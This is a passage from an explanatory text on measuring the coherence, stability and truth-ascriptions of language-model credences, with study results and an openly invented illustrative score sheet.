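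For each pair of statements, the probes gave nine probabilities, those of "true", "false" and "neither" for each of P, x and the conditional sentence. A pair is exactly coherent if one probability distribution could produce all nine. At most 0.206 per cent of the pairs passed this test in any combination of model and subject. The pass rate alone exaggerates the models' incoherence, because the typical RMS change needed to make a pair coherent was only 0.015 for the locations of cities, 0.052 for medical treatments and 0.062 for word definitions.

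These distances support Staffel's emphasis on degrees, since a test that almost every pair fails cannot separate good models from bad ones. They do not establish that the models' beliefs as a whole are nearly coherent, because the test takes two statements at a time. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.50 in each of Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne being the capital of Australia, and is certain that at most one of them is. Any two of these credences are coherent together, but all three are not, because they sum to more than 1. The distances also depend on the researchers' rule for conditionals, which counts "Given x, P" as neither true nor false when x is false.

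Stability had some connection with behaviour. The researchers paired beliefs of similar probability and challenged the model three times with remarks such as "I'm not convinced". The less stable beliefs moved more, on average, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. But the effect was small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36. Stability is also not always desirable, since a model that never gives up a false belief counts as stable.

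### Support and refutation

A credence of 0.50 can mean that a model has no information about a statement or that it has strong but conflicting information. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) distinguish these cases by asking the model separately whether it can verify the statement and whether it can refute it. The two answers give four main results: verified only, refuted only, both or neither.

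One study tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 400 difficult science questions and 400 short factual questions, each with a proposed answer. The models both verified and refuted the answer for about 30 per cent of the items. The three larger models did neither for about 11 per cent, and the three smaller ones for about 20 per cent. The models gave a clear verdict, verifying or refuting the answer but not both, for only 50 to 59 per cent of the items. These verdicts were right more often than the models' answers when they simply had to choose true or false. Much newer models might contradict themselves less often.

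This method helps to distinguish non-closure from denial. Suppose the model verifies p and does not refute it. If it neither verifies nor refutes Tp, it lacks support for Tp, which is non-closure. If it refutes Tp without verifying it, it denies Tp. If it both verifies and refutes Tp, its answers about Tp contradict each other, and scoring them as a credence of 0.50 would hide the contradiction. However, the wording of "Can you verify this?" and "Can you refute this?" may bias the model towards answering "yes" to each.

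Allen and colleagues want to use the results in a logic where a contradiction does not imply every other statement. The language model supplies values only for simple statements, and the logic calculates the rest. For example, it gives the negation of a statement the same two values in reverse order. If a designer added "it is true that" (T) as an operator that leaves both values unchanged, Tp would get the same result as p. The combined system would then satisfy closure between p and Tp by design, so a researcher studying the language model would still have to ask it about Tp directly.

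### A score sheet for one model

The sheet below gives scores for the invented model from the five-claim table. Three of the claims are true (about Canberra, Ottawa and boiling water) and two are false (about Toronto and the Great Wall). The accuracy figures are Brier scores averaged over statements. The declared list contains two inferences, from p to Tp and from Tp to p. The figure for the gap after reasoning is also invented.

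| Measure | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on claims | 0.019 | 0.250 for a credence of 0.50 in everything |
| Accuracy on truth-ascriptions | 0.033 | 0.035 for paraphrases of the claims |
| Excess mismatch | 0.05 | 0 if truth-ascriptions differ from claims no more than paraphrases do |
| RMS distance from coherence | 0.060 | 0.031 for claims and their paraphrases |
| Mean gap after reasoning, with both questions in one conversation | 0.03 | 0.11 in separate conversations |

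The model is less accurate on truth-ascriptions than on claims, but no worse than on paraphrases, so the accuracy figures alone give no reason to think the word "true" is the cause. The figures also depend on how many of the claims are true. For the three true claims, the average score worsens from 0.005 for p to 0.046 for Tp. For the two false ones, it improves from 0.038 to 0.014, because the model's lower credences in Tp are closer to the truth. A test with mostly false claims would make the model look better at judging truth-ascriptions.

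The distances for separate rules do not simply add up when the rules are on the same list. If the list contained only the rule that Ottawa and Toronto are not both the capital of Canada, the RMS distance over all ten credences would be 0.016, because the model's credences in those two claims are 0.95 and 0.12, which sum to 1.07. Adding this rule to the equivalence of p and Tp leaves the distance at 0.060. Matching each p with its Tp gives 0.915 for Ottawa and 0.085 for Toronto, which sum to exactly 1, so the correction for the equivalence also satisfies the rule about the two cities.

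Correction after reasoning should be reported separately because a model can become more coherent while becoming less accurate. If it closed every gap by raising its credence in Tp to match its credence in p, its truth-ascriptions would become more accurate for true claims and less accurate for false ones. Matta and colleagues report a similar separation in real models, where written reasoning improved usefulness scores but did not restore coherence.

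Adding up the lines would be misleading because the gap of 0.20 for Canberra would count twice, once in the excess mismatch and once in the distance from coherence. A model could also get a better total by having vague but consistent credences. For example, a second model might have a credence of 0.80 in every true claim and 0.25 in every false one, whatever the wording. Its accuracy scores would both be 0.049 and its other three lines would be zero. Its total would be about 0.10, which is better than the first model's 0.19, even though its average error on the plain claims is more than two and a half times as large. The first model is better for answering plain questions, but someone building a system that rewords statements several times might reasonably prefer the second.
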